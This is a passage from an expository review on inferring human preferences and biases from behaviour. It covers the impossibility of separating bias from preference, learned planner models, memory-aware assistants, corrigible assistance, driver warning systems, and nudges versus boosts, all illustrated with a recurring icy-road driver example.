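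Building cognitive structure into a model doesn't have to make its predictions worse, though. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a model based on a few established ideas about memory. CORE stores surprising information, forgets at a rate that depends on the context, and works in layers from simple features to abstract ones. Binz and Schulz fitted it to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments. On sessions not used for fitting, it predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters. When used to simulate participants in the experiments, CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects checked. The effects it missed include a framing effect in moral dilemmas, perhaps because CORE has no information about the world outside the experiments.

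Differences in what the two models assume may explain why this result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that plain imitation predicts single actions best. Kim and colleagues' model has to explain every action by a reward function and a plan. CORE doesn't have to, and it has a memory but no separate representation of what a person wants or which objects she has noticed. Both studies tested new sessions or situations from familiar tasks, so neither shows how well the models would do on an unfamiliar one.

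For some kinds of help, it is enough to predict what the driver will do. If an assistant expects her to cross the ice tomorrow with 90% probability, it can get the brakes ready or tell the cars behind to keep their distance, whatever her reasons are. Deciding whether to warn her is harder, because the assistant has to predict what she would do if she knew about the ice. With an explicit model of her attention, it can add the ice to her construal and work out her new plan. The warning is worth giving if she would then go round, but will only annoy her if she would cross anyway. An imitation model could learn how she responds from drives on which someone had warned her about ice, but records of her ordinary commute contain none.

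## Can behaviour alone separate a bias from a preference?

An assistant that sees the driver cross the ice has to decide how much of that choice comes from her preferences and how much from her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to separate the two.

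### Any wants can explain any behaviour

Write R for the driver's reward function, p for her planner and π for her policy. The planner turns the reward function into the policy:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and is looking for a planner p and a reward function R that together produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every R has a planner that produces π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. An observer could therefore claim that the driver wants only to play the piano, and explain her behaviour by saying that she is extremely bad at pursuing that goal.

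Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such pairs, which they call degenerate. All of them fit the driver on the icy road perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what she does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and crosses the ice for no reason |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to cross the ice and never makes a mistake |
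| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates crossing the ice and always does what she hates |

An assistant would act differently on each of these explanations, even though they look silly. If she wants nothing, it has no reason to help her. If she wants exactly what she does, it should help her onto the ice. If she hates everything she does, it should keep her off the ice, but also stop her from braking at red lights.

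The opposite preferences can also explain the same behaviour. Suppose the driver wants to arrive with the car undamaged but overlooks ice. She would drive exactly the same way if every reward were reversed, so that she wanted to crash and not to arrive, and her planner were otherwise the same but reversed the rewards back before planning.

### Why more data does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming he knows the driver's whole policy, including what she would do on roads she will never see. He can already predict her every move, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. It would not help him choose among the explanations above, because they all predict the same moves.

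More data can resolve a milder kind of ambiguity. If the observer knew that she planned perfectly, one road might not tell him whether she was in a hurry or liked the view, but he could find out by watching her on others. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to identify her rewards up to a constant, if her actions have sufficiently different effects in them. If he doesn't know how she plans, watching her on more roads doesn't settle the question, because a planner that acts the same way whatever its rewards could still explain every choice.

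Even if the observer assumes that a person is rational and that only her beliefs may be wrong, her behaviour does not determine her preferences. Rawat and Rust calculate that with 10 situations and 3 actions in each, her policy gives 20 independent probabilities, from which the observer must infer 321 unknown numbers for her rewards, beliefs and discount rate. They also describe a reward function that fits anybody's behaviour, the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action. For a driver who crosses the ice on nine trips out of ten, these rewards are about −0.1 for crossing and −2.3 for going round. A Boltzmann-rational driver with these rewards crosses on exactly nine trips out of ten, however slippery the ice is.

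An observer can also confuse a person's bias with the world she lives in. Biechy and colleagues study someone who chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the results, and an observer who sees only her choices. Suppose she eats at two cafés, which serve good meals 20% and 60% of the time, but she experiences half of all bad meals as good. To her, the cafés seem good 60% and 80% of the time. Each week, her choices will have the same probabilities as those of an unbiased person in a town where the cafés really are that good. An observer who sees only where she eats can't tell the two people apart, though tasting the food himself would give him a way to.

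Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the same problem in a 2015 essay. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of experiences, and argued that inferring what the person wants from this table was still an open problem. Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but an assistant that followed a perfectly accurate model of the driver would cross the ice just as she does. To do better, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn that from more accurate predictions. Christiano thought that simple assumptions about error could work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not in designing a city or running a company.

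### What the regret bound says

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much harm an assistant could do if it knew nothing about the planner. They measure this by *regret*, the gap between what the assistant achieves for the person and the best it could have achieved. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the assistant does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the assistant's regret at least half of the maximum.

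To see why, suppose the best thing an assistant could do for the driver is worth 100 to her and the worst is worth −100. If her wants were exactly reversed, every value would change sign. An action worth x under her original wants has a regret of 100 − x under those wants and 100 + x under the reversed ones. These add up to 200, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them must be 100 or more. Even an action worth 0, halfway between the best and the worst, has a regret of 100 in both cases.

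This is a worst case, and few people would worry about drivers who secretly want to crash. An assistant that gave such drivers a probability of one in a million could safely ignore them. But the reversed driver behaves like everyone else, so the assistant couldn't have learned that probability by watching people drive, and someone has to supply it.

### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

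Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might hope it would rule out the explanation that a driver wants to crash but chooses actions that prevent it.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function gives the driver's policy π, so no explanation can be much simpler than π. But each of the three degenerate pairs consists of π and a few extra lines of code, such as "for any rewards, do this", so all three are close to the simplest explanation possible. The mirror image of the true explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Simplicity therefore barely helps to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

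How firm this result is depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation takes a single character and every other explanation takes millions. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, like reversing a sign, take only short programs. They call their results semi-formal because they leave it to intuition how short these programs must be. They also considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and found that Occam's razor still fails.

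They also argue, as a conjecture, that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, partly because it would need so much detail. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account would have to state how strong the effect is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

That argument has a gap, because a true account of someone's wants and biases could be very complicated and still be the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour. If the brain that produces her behaviour contains something like wants and something like a planner, describing those might be the shortest way to describe what she does, but nobody knows whether it is.

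Even then, the reversed driver would be almost as simple an explanation. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits would make the reversed driver about a thousand times less likely. But in a language built around minimising costs instead of maximising rewards, the true explanation could be the one that needs the ten extra bits.

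Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that behaviour alone cannot give an observer the *normative assumptions* he needs, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonably rational. They compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. Their theorem doesn't show that the observer needs many assumptions or controversial ones. For example, assuming that people are usually better at getting what they want than at avoiding it is enough to rule out the reversed driver.

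### Assuming the form of the bias

Evans and colleagues got from doughnuts to a preference for vegetarian food by deciding beforehand what kinds of mistake a person can make. Their model describes her by five things: how much she likes each restaurant, what she believes about which ones are open, what type of planner she has, how impatient she is and how random her choices are. Calling all five together θ, the observer computes

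P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The first factor on the right is how likely her walk would be if θ described her, and the second is how plausible θ was before she set out. The observer compares every combination of tastes and weaknesses, and so infers both together.

The model allows three types of planner. One type isn't subject to temptation. A *naive* planner is tempted but doesn't expect to be, so she takes the shortest route to the café, comes to the doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A *sophisticated* planner knows her weakness and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

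A naive planner who set off towards the café but gave in to doughnuts on the way must prefer the café from a distance, though not by very much. The model's only other explanation is that she acts largely at random. A sophisticated planner's detour is more ambiguous, because she may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

The model doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Evans and colleagues excluded indifferent and anti-greedy planners by assumption. But the model can be wrong if it also leaves out a real motive. Some participants in their experiments could explain a visit to the doughnut shop by a wish for variety, which the model cannot represent. The conclusions also depend on P(θ). For example, the 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café rises if the observer initially considers very random behaviour less likely.

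Evans and colleagues checked the model against human judgement. When 50 people saw the same three outings, 54% said that the person preferred the café. This is close to the model's answer but also to an even split, and agreement with people shows only that the model's assumptions are similar to theirs. In another experiment, 71 people explained a single walk without being told what the person liked or knew. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation.

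### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who blames impatience might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a system trying to help might delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Shah and colleagues wanted a system to learn that students underestimate how long papers take.

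One approach trains a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function as input and outputting a policy. Once the network imitates a person well, the system can adjust the rewards until the network's output matches what the person did.

Because of the impossibility result, they still had to assume that a person plans the same way on similar maps, and they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the system knew what the person wanted on some maps and learned from those how the person plans. In the other, it didn't know what the person wanted on any map but assumed that people are close to optimal, so the network started as an imitation of a perfect planner and then adapted.

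Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some were too confident or too cautious about giving in, and some also acted partly at random. Each score in the table is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred reward function.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
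| Learn the planner, knowing some of the rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Learning from scratch gave the best predictions, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of their moves on maps with new walls, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner.

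Learning the planner also introduced errors, because the neural network planned imprecisely, and these errors lowered the score more than learning the biases raised it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed rationality, the score for perfect planners rose from about 87% to 98.1%. The exact calculation also beat both successful learning methods on every biased person whose behaviour had no random element, even though it wrongly assumed they were rational. With people who acted partly at random, its score fell as low as 8.7%.

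It probably did so well despite a wrong assumption because most of these biases didn't stop people from reaching the best spot on the map, and knowing that spot was nearly enough for a high score. Similarly, the driver's trips clearly show that she wants to get to work. They mislead an observer only about the ice, and that mistake would barely lower the observer's score on a test that rewards finding the destination.

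### How people read one another

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied how people do this when someone may have overlooked part of her surroundings. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she buys her coffee at the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she prefers it.

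Rane and colleagues studied this with mazes made of notched blocks, like those in the earlier research on rigid planning. They showed 100 people the routes of four characters, each through three mazes, and asked whether each character had realised she could walk through the notches and which of two goals she preferred. The hard case was a character who preferred the pink goal and ignored the notches. She went to the pink goal in the one maze where she could reach it without a notch, and to the yellow goal in the other two.

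In that case, 70% of participants correctly said that she preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% were right. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method assumed that she knew about the notches. Because she went to yellow more often, it inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow. A model that inferred her preference and her construal together gave the correct answer.

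However, the instructions told participants that each character would always choose her preferred goal if she thought she could reach it, and that she might not be paying attention to the notches. These are the same assumptions that the theorem requires. So the experiment shows that most people can use such assumptions well, but not that they would have come up with them on their own. An observer on a real road also has no list of the things a driver might have missed.

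### What other evidence can add

Besides observing steering and speed, an assistant may be able to listen to the driver, watch her eyes, or tell her about the ice and see what she does. But what she says and where she looks are also behaviour, and a strange enough planner can explain them too. This evidence helps only if the observer assumes something about how it relates to what she wants.

If a driver says that she wants to arrive safely, an observer has to assume that she is sincere, that she knows her own mind and that her statement covers the trade-off in question. Knowing her goal can then reveal a lot about her beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. By taking that goal as given and placing some restrictions on what players could believe, the researchers inferred how each server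 thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. A driver's goals are less clear, since most people want to be both safe and punctual and have never worked out how much of one they would give up for the other.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested whether preferences measured one at a time predict choices in which those preferences conflict. They instructed language models to take on 24 different sets of priorities, such as concern for the environment, and measured each model's preferences with 15 standard tests from economics and psychology. They then had each model play three games that set its own payoff against other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. For the games, they estimated preferences together with flaws such as short-sighted planning and a habit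 of repeating the last action. Preferences from the standard tests did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games, but choices in one game helped to predict choices in the others. People may well be more consistent than language models, but the result is still a reason to ask the driver how much time she would give up to avoid a particular risk, and not just whether she values safety.

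Watching where a person looks tells an observer something about how they decide, which can matter when the action alone is ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who has a strong hand and calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want him to win. If she judges her chances from the cards, she expects to win and is after the money, but if she judges them from his confident manner, she expects to lose and is trying to please him. Similarly, a driver who looks at the ice, slows down and then crosses has probably accepted the risk. But the observer has to assume that people notice what they look at, which isn't always true.

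The smoker's regret after each cigarette is good evidence of a bias, but only if his calm judgement afterwards reflects what he wants better than the craving did. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes and feels guilty only because of his family might dispute that. Regret also depends on luck. A driver who knowingly takes a sensible risk will regret it if she crashes, but she will not regret failing to see ice on the road if she gets across safely.

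The most direct test for an oversight is to tell the driver about the ice. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that she accepts the risk and that she overlooks the ice. After a warning, she will cross on 90% of trips if she accepts the risk, but on only 5% if she had overlooked the ice. If she goes round after a single warning, the odds that she had overlooked it rise to 0.95 to 0.10, or nearly ten to one. This assumes that she heard and believed the warning, and that it changed what she knew but not what she wanted. A driver who goes round because she feels watched would mislead the observer. The test also can't identify temptation, since the smoker already knows the facts.

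Biechy and colleagues analyse a harsher test for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer makes the option a person favours fail several times in a row. An unbiased person loses faith in it and switches, while a strongly biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. If the person starts out confident enough in the option, the observer can use a limited number of failures to tell the two apart as accurately as they want. The test doesn't work for every bias. Someone who overlooks some of her successes but registers every failure reacts to a run of failures just as an unbiased person would. The test may also be impractical, since a carmaker, for example, is unlikely to make drivers slip in order to test them.

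Finally, the observer could rely on what most people would call a mistake. Nearly everyone would agree that a driver who slides into a parked car didn't mean to, and a system could learn many such judgements from people. It would have to assume that their agreement reflects something about the driver rather than a shared prejudice. Armstrong and Mindermann point to research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People would probably agree even less about the driver who passes a café and carries on to the office.

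How much an observer can infer about someone's preferences depends on what he assumes about her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines someone who is still learning what is good for her. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero over time, he can work out which action she likes best in each situation, but in general nothing about how she ranks the rest. If he assumes Boltzmann rationality, he can bound his error on all her rewards, but real people don't satisfy that assumption.

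The passenger may not need to settle on one explanation of the driver's behaviour. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the action that does best under the least favourable of them. If the driver has either overlooked the ice or accepted the risk, a warning does little harm in either case, whereas silence could be disastrous if she has overlooked the ice, and taking the wheel would override her if she has accepted the risk. But the method only works after someone has ruled out the possibility that she wants to crash. Otherwise, the regret bound applies and no action is safe.

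## How should a system's help change once it knows about a bias?

An assistant that infers the driver has overlooked the ice still has to choose how to help. It can stay silent, draw her attention to the patch with a light or a sound, remind her of the frost warning she heard at breakfast, explain how slippery the road is, recommend the left side, or take the wheel. Every option except silence interrupts her. A recommendation also puts some pressure on her decision, and taking the wheel takes the decision away from her.

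Suppose the driver loses 2 points when a warning interrupts her and 15 when the assistant takes the wheel from her. With a parked car beside the ice, crossing the ice is about 40 points worse for her than going round it. If an estimate of her attentional bias makes the assistant 90% sure that she has missed the ice, a timely warning gains her 0.9 × 40 − 2 = 34 points on average, and taking the wheel gains her 0.9 × 40 − 15 = 21. If she is so close that she could react in time to only one warning in ten, a warning gains her 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 − 2 = 1.6 points, and taking the wheel is far better. If there is nothing near the ice for her to hit, the assistant should keep quiet.

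These calculations are easy once the assistant knows how she will respond. A warning helps only if it changes her beliefs, and a recommendation helps only if she follows it.

### An assistant for a forgetful user

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, built an assistant that learns when to step in for simulated users with poor memory. Each user starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom holds an object, such as a ball, and a matching object marks one of the two arms at the top. The user has to look at the object in the room, remember it and walk to the matching arm. It earns more for arriving sooner and nothing for choosing the wrong arm.

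At each step, the user forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability θ, the decay rate. If θ is 0.4, the user still remembers a single sighting after two steps with probability 0.6² = 0.36. If the user has three sightings, each two steps old, it still remembers at least one with probability 1 − 0.64³ = 0.74. The user plans as well as it can with the memory it has. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At a decay rate of 0.4, it looks several times before leaving. At 0.7, it forgets on the way and goes back to check, and at 1 it guesses an arm without looking.

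The assistant sees the user's surroundings and moves, but neither its decay rate nor what it currently remembers. Working through every possible history of the user's memory would soon take far too long. Zhu and colleagues therefore use *nested particle filtering*, which keeps a limited set of guesses, called particles, and gives each a weight. The outer guesses are decay rates. Each decay rate has its own set of inner guesses about what the user remembers. After every move, the assistant updates them in four steps:

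1. It adds the user's latest observation to each guessed memory and deletes old sightings at random, at the decay rate that the memory belongs to.
2. It works out what a user with that memory would believe, and how likely such a user would be to make the move that the real one made.
3. It multiplies the weight of each guessed memory by that likelihood, and the weight of each decay rate by the average likelihood across its memories.
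4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the user turns back halfway along the hallway. If the decay rate is 0, every guessed memory still contains the ball, and turning back has a probability of, say, 0.01. If the rate is 0.7, perhaps 80 of 100 guessed memories have lost the ball, and a user who has lost it turns back with probability 0.9. The average likelihood is then about 0.72, so this one move shifts the odds towards 0.7 by a factor of 72. Nearly all the weight among the guessed memories for 0.7 also moves to those without the ball. The assistant has learned that this user is forgetful and that the user has forgotten the ball this time.

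In the simulations, the error in the estimated decay rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. After 100 steps, the average error was about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. But different decay rates can produce similar moves. In one run, the estimate stayed split between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while before settling on the true value of 0.4.

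The assistant knew which arm was right. At each step it could do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or suggest the next move for a larger one. Zhu and colleagues trained it by trial and error to maximise the user's reward minus these penalties. It learned to leave users alone at decay rates up to 0.3. From 0.4 to 0.8, it gave many more reminders and suggestions, often just before the user had to choose an arm. From 0.9 upwards it favoured suggestions, because these users would forget a reminder almost at once.

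This pattern is sensible, but it partly follows from how Zhu and colleagues assumed users respond. Their users always believe a reminder, but follow a suggested move only when they are unsure what to do. A user who has forgotten the object is unsure, so suggestions work. The driver who has overlooked the ice is sure the road is clear, so under the same assumptions she would ignore "keep left" but respond to "ice ahead". Information can therefore help with an oversight even when a recommendation alone would not.

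The assistant also had the correct model of how memory fades, and it knew the user's goal and the true layout of the maze. Zhu and colleagues list the simple memory model as a limitation. They report which kinds of help the assistant chose, but not how much better users did with that help.

### Suggestions that a person can judge

People may also turn down good advice because they can't tell whether it is good. A programmer who asks for help with her code may reject a sweeping rewrite that would take her all afternoon to check, and accept a small patch that does less. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, describe this with the formula

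P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(gain − ρd²)))

Here the gain is how much better the suggestion is by the person's own standards, and d is how far it departs from what she has now. ρ measures how hard she finds it to evaluate changes, and κ measures how decisively she responds to the difference. The table covers one of their illustrations, with κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and the gain equal to d.

| Distance | Gain | Difficulty of evaluating | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
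|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The last column gives the Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer helps to estimate ρ. It is highest for a suggestion that the person will probably refuse. She would accept a tiny change and refuse a huge one almost regardless of ρ, so neither answer reveals much. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative distance is always one at which she is more likely to refuse than accept.

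Zhu and colleagues compared an assistant that only tries to get its next suggestion accepted with one that plans two suggestions ahead and considers what it would learn from each answer. Each simulated user wanted to reach one of four end points in a branching network, and the assistant had five suggestions to get them there. When suggestions were hard to evaluate, the assistant that planned ahead succeeded in 51.5% of runs. An assistant that also learned about the user but considered only the next answer succeeded in 21.5%. Planning ahead brought no gain when suggestions were easier to evaluate.

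A second task tested whether the benefit came only from looking further ahead. An assistant that looked two steps ahead but ignored what it might learn in between succeeded 55.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for one that took that learning into account.

No people took part in these tests either, and the size of a change is a crude measure of how hard it is to check. The simulated users also didn't mind refusing suggestions, whereas a real driver would soon tire of an assistant that made suggestions just to see which ones she refused. But a real driver also finds some suggestions harder to check than others. She can check "ice ahead" by looking up, but she can't check "take the valley road, because the hill will freeze by six" from the driver's seat. If she ignores the advice to take the valley road, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she prefers the hill.

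### Letting a person correct the assistant

People can correct a helper explicitly, by refusing its help, or through what they do next. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that the usual way of inferring goals can make the second kind of correction impossible.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the person knows which of two shapes she wants. Two blocks are in place and two remain. Shape A needs both of them at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose she wants A, but the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants B. She puts her block at the side. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. In that case, someone who wants A would always make this move and someone who wants B would make it half the time, so the robot's probability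 for A becomes

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting her own block on top would have been no better, because the robot would have taken it as proof that she wanted B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, she gets B whatever she does. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, since the calculation already assumes she makes no mistakes.

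Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that she chooses her move with the robot's reaction in mind. If she wanted B, she would put her block on top, because that would make her goal clear without any disadvantage to her. When she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants A and puts its own block there too. She can therefore correct the robot in one move, however confident it was that she wanted B.

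The method works only if each goal has its own signal and giving that signal doesn't set the person back. An algorithm checks both conditions first. The only test so far is a set of calculations on the block example, which assume a person who reasons almost perfectly about the robot. Earlier researchers worried that such a robot would misread people who aren't trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome.

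That is a good argument for treating deliberate cues in this way. If the driver steers against the assistant or cancels its route, she probably means something by it. But she isn't communicating anything when she drives over ice she hasn't seen. The assistant has to decide first whether she is communicating, because if it treated her path as a signal, it could become certain of a preference she doesn't have, which is worse than the ordinary mistake.

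### Warnings tested on drivers

A driver who glances at her phone at a red light needs no warning, but she may need one if she is still looking down when her car starts to creep towards the one ahead. *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents TriDrive, a system that makes this distinction by combining video of the driver with data about the car and the road.

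Fourteen people drove their own cars along the same route with TriDrive and with the driver monitor of openpilot, an existing driver-assistance system. The devices looked identical, and drivers didn't know which system was which. On seven-point scales, they rated TriDrive's warnings 1.79 points higher for appropriateness and 2.67 points higher for timeliness, but also 1.17 points higher for annoyance. Seven preferred TriDrive overall, four preferred openpilot and three had no preference, so it's unclear from this study whether the better timing was worth the annoyance.

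Some drivers complained that TriDrive's warnings were frequent or loud. Wang and colleagues did not fully compare how many warnings each system gave, so TriDrive's advantage in timeliness may come partly from warning more often. A separate test used 509 recorded moments, of which human judges said 63 deserved a warning. When people drove without driver assistance, TriDrive scored a moment that deserved a warning above one that didn't 72.5% of the time, against 56.3% for a baseline modelled on openpilot. When a driver-assistance system was engaged, the baseline did better (74.6% against 66.4%), though that comparison included only 32 moments that deserved a warning.

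Drivers in the study could tell a well-timed warning from a late one, but they resented some of the well-timed ones. The study provides no evidence about crashes. It only indirectly supports fitting warnings to a person's biases, because TriDrive reacts to what a driver is currently doing and doesn't estimate what she tends to overlook.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the content of the help also matters. In the study, 48 people supervised a simulated car that partly drove itself and sometimes missed a hazard and gave no alarm. One group saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around everything the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another group saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

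The boxes raised drivers' awareness of the situation by 0.61 points compared with no display, where the average score was 5.2. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered awareness by 0.45 points. The path also raised trust from a typical level of about 46, by 16 points on its own and 21 with the boxes, which is the wrong effect when the car is about to hit a pedestrian.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. More aware drivers did so more often, so the boxes may have helped indirectly. With only 12 people for each display, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect. Its clearest lesson for an assistant is that more information isn't always more helpful. A drawing of the driver's route may distract her from the ice she needs to notice.

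### Changing the choice instead of interrupting

A helper can also change how a choice is presented. Behavioural economists call this a *nudge* if it shifts what people do without removing options or changing incentives. The best-known example is the default, the option people get if they do nothing. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) recounts, Madrian and Shea found that automatic enrolment raised new employees' participation in a US retirement plan from 49% to 86%. Chetty and colleagues found that automatic contributions in Denmark worked far better than tax subsidies, which raised saving by only one cent per dollar spent.

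Designers usually find nudges like these by intuition and trial and error. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) propose computing them from a resource-rational model of the person. The designer describes the person's decision as a series of mental steps, each of which takes effort, then lists possible changes, such as making some steps easier, and states the nudge's goal. A computer then searches for the change that best achieves that goal.

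The researchers tested this with a game in which people chose between six gambles. Each gamble had three possible payouts, some of them hidden, and people lost a point for every click towards revealing one. The nudge reduced the number of clicks needed to reveal certain payouts, within a fixed budget. The researchers chose the reductions to maximise the value of a person's choice minus the effort of making it, and participants made better decisions with less effort. They could just as easily have chosen reductions that maximised the chance of people picking a particular gamble, whether or not it was good for them.

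This method is demanding because the helper has to know what the options are worth to the person before deciding which facts to show her. A helper who knows that much could recommend the best option instead. The advantage of the nudge is that she still looks at the facts and can reach a different conclusion.

*Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023) develops the approach further. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) describe its experiments and reanalyse some of the data. In one experiment, people chose between baskets of prizes with hidden contents and paid to look inside. Sometimes the game offered them the basket with the most prizes as a default. Cherep and colleagues estimate that people earned 160.9 points without the default and 174.9 with it. Choosing at random earns 150 points and the best possible strategy earns 183.6, so the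 default raised people's share of the possible improvement over chance from about a third to about three quarters.

The basket with the most prizes is the best one when all prizes are worth the same. A player who cares mostly about one prize might do better to decline the default and look for herself. This is a general weakness of defaults, which help people whose wants resemble those the designer had in mind. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that judging whether a nudge makes people better off requires knowing the context.

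Cherep and colleagues then ran the same experiments on eight language models, most of which reacted to nudges much more strongly than people did. For example, the default raised GPT-4o Mini's earnings from 143 to 179.5 points. This matters to anyone who hopes to escape her own biases by letting a language model choose for her, though it isn't a replication with people.

### Training people to plan

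A default has to be set up again for every new choice, but training could last longer. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call an intervention a *boost* if it builds a person's competence and a *nudge* if it targets behaviour directly.

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested software that trains people to look further ahead. Participants moved a spider through a web in three steps and could gain or lose up to $4 at the first stop, $8 at the second and $48 at the last. The amounts were hidden, and uncovering one cost $1. The best strategy is to uncover the possible last stops first and, if one is worth $48, go there without uncovering anything else.

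After every click, the software calculated

loss = value of the best available click − value of the click made

It gave one group feedback on how they planned, by turning the loss into a waiting time and highlighting the clicks that would have been better. A second group got feedback only on their moves, such as "You should have gone left", and a third got none. All three groups then took a test without feedback. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing a path at random, and 100 is the score of the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

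| Test | No feedback | Feedback on moves | Feedback on planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 77.0 | 73.5 | 94.4 |
| Longer task, five steps | 57.5 | 57.0 | 74.6 |
| Longer task, a day later | 57.6 | 49.0 | 81.2 |
| Training and test in a web where no stop matters more than another | 59.0 | 63.0 | 77.2 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 43.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 |

The effect is large on similar tasks and lasts at least a day. It is much weaker on the road trip, where people had to find cheap hotels and finish in a city with an airport. Trained people did better on it than people who got no feedback, but their lead over people who got feedback on their moves could have been chance. Nearly all the trained people had learned to start from the end in the web, yet they checked an airport hotel first on only 46% of the road-trip problems, compared with 39% in both of the other groups that had practised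 on the web. Callaway and colleagues expect even less to carry over outside an experiment, where nothing would suggest to people that the two tasks are related.

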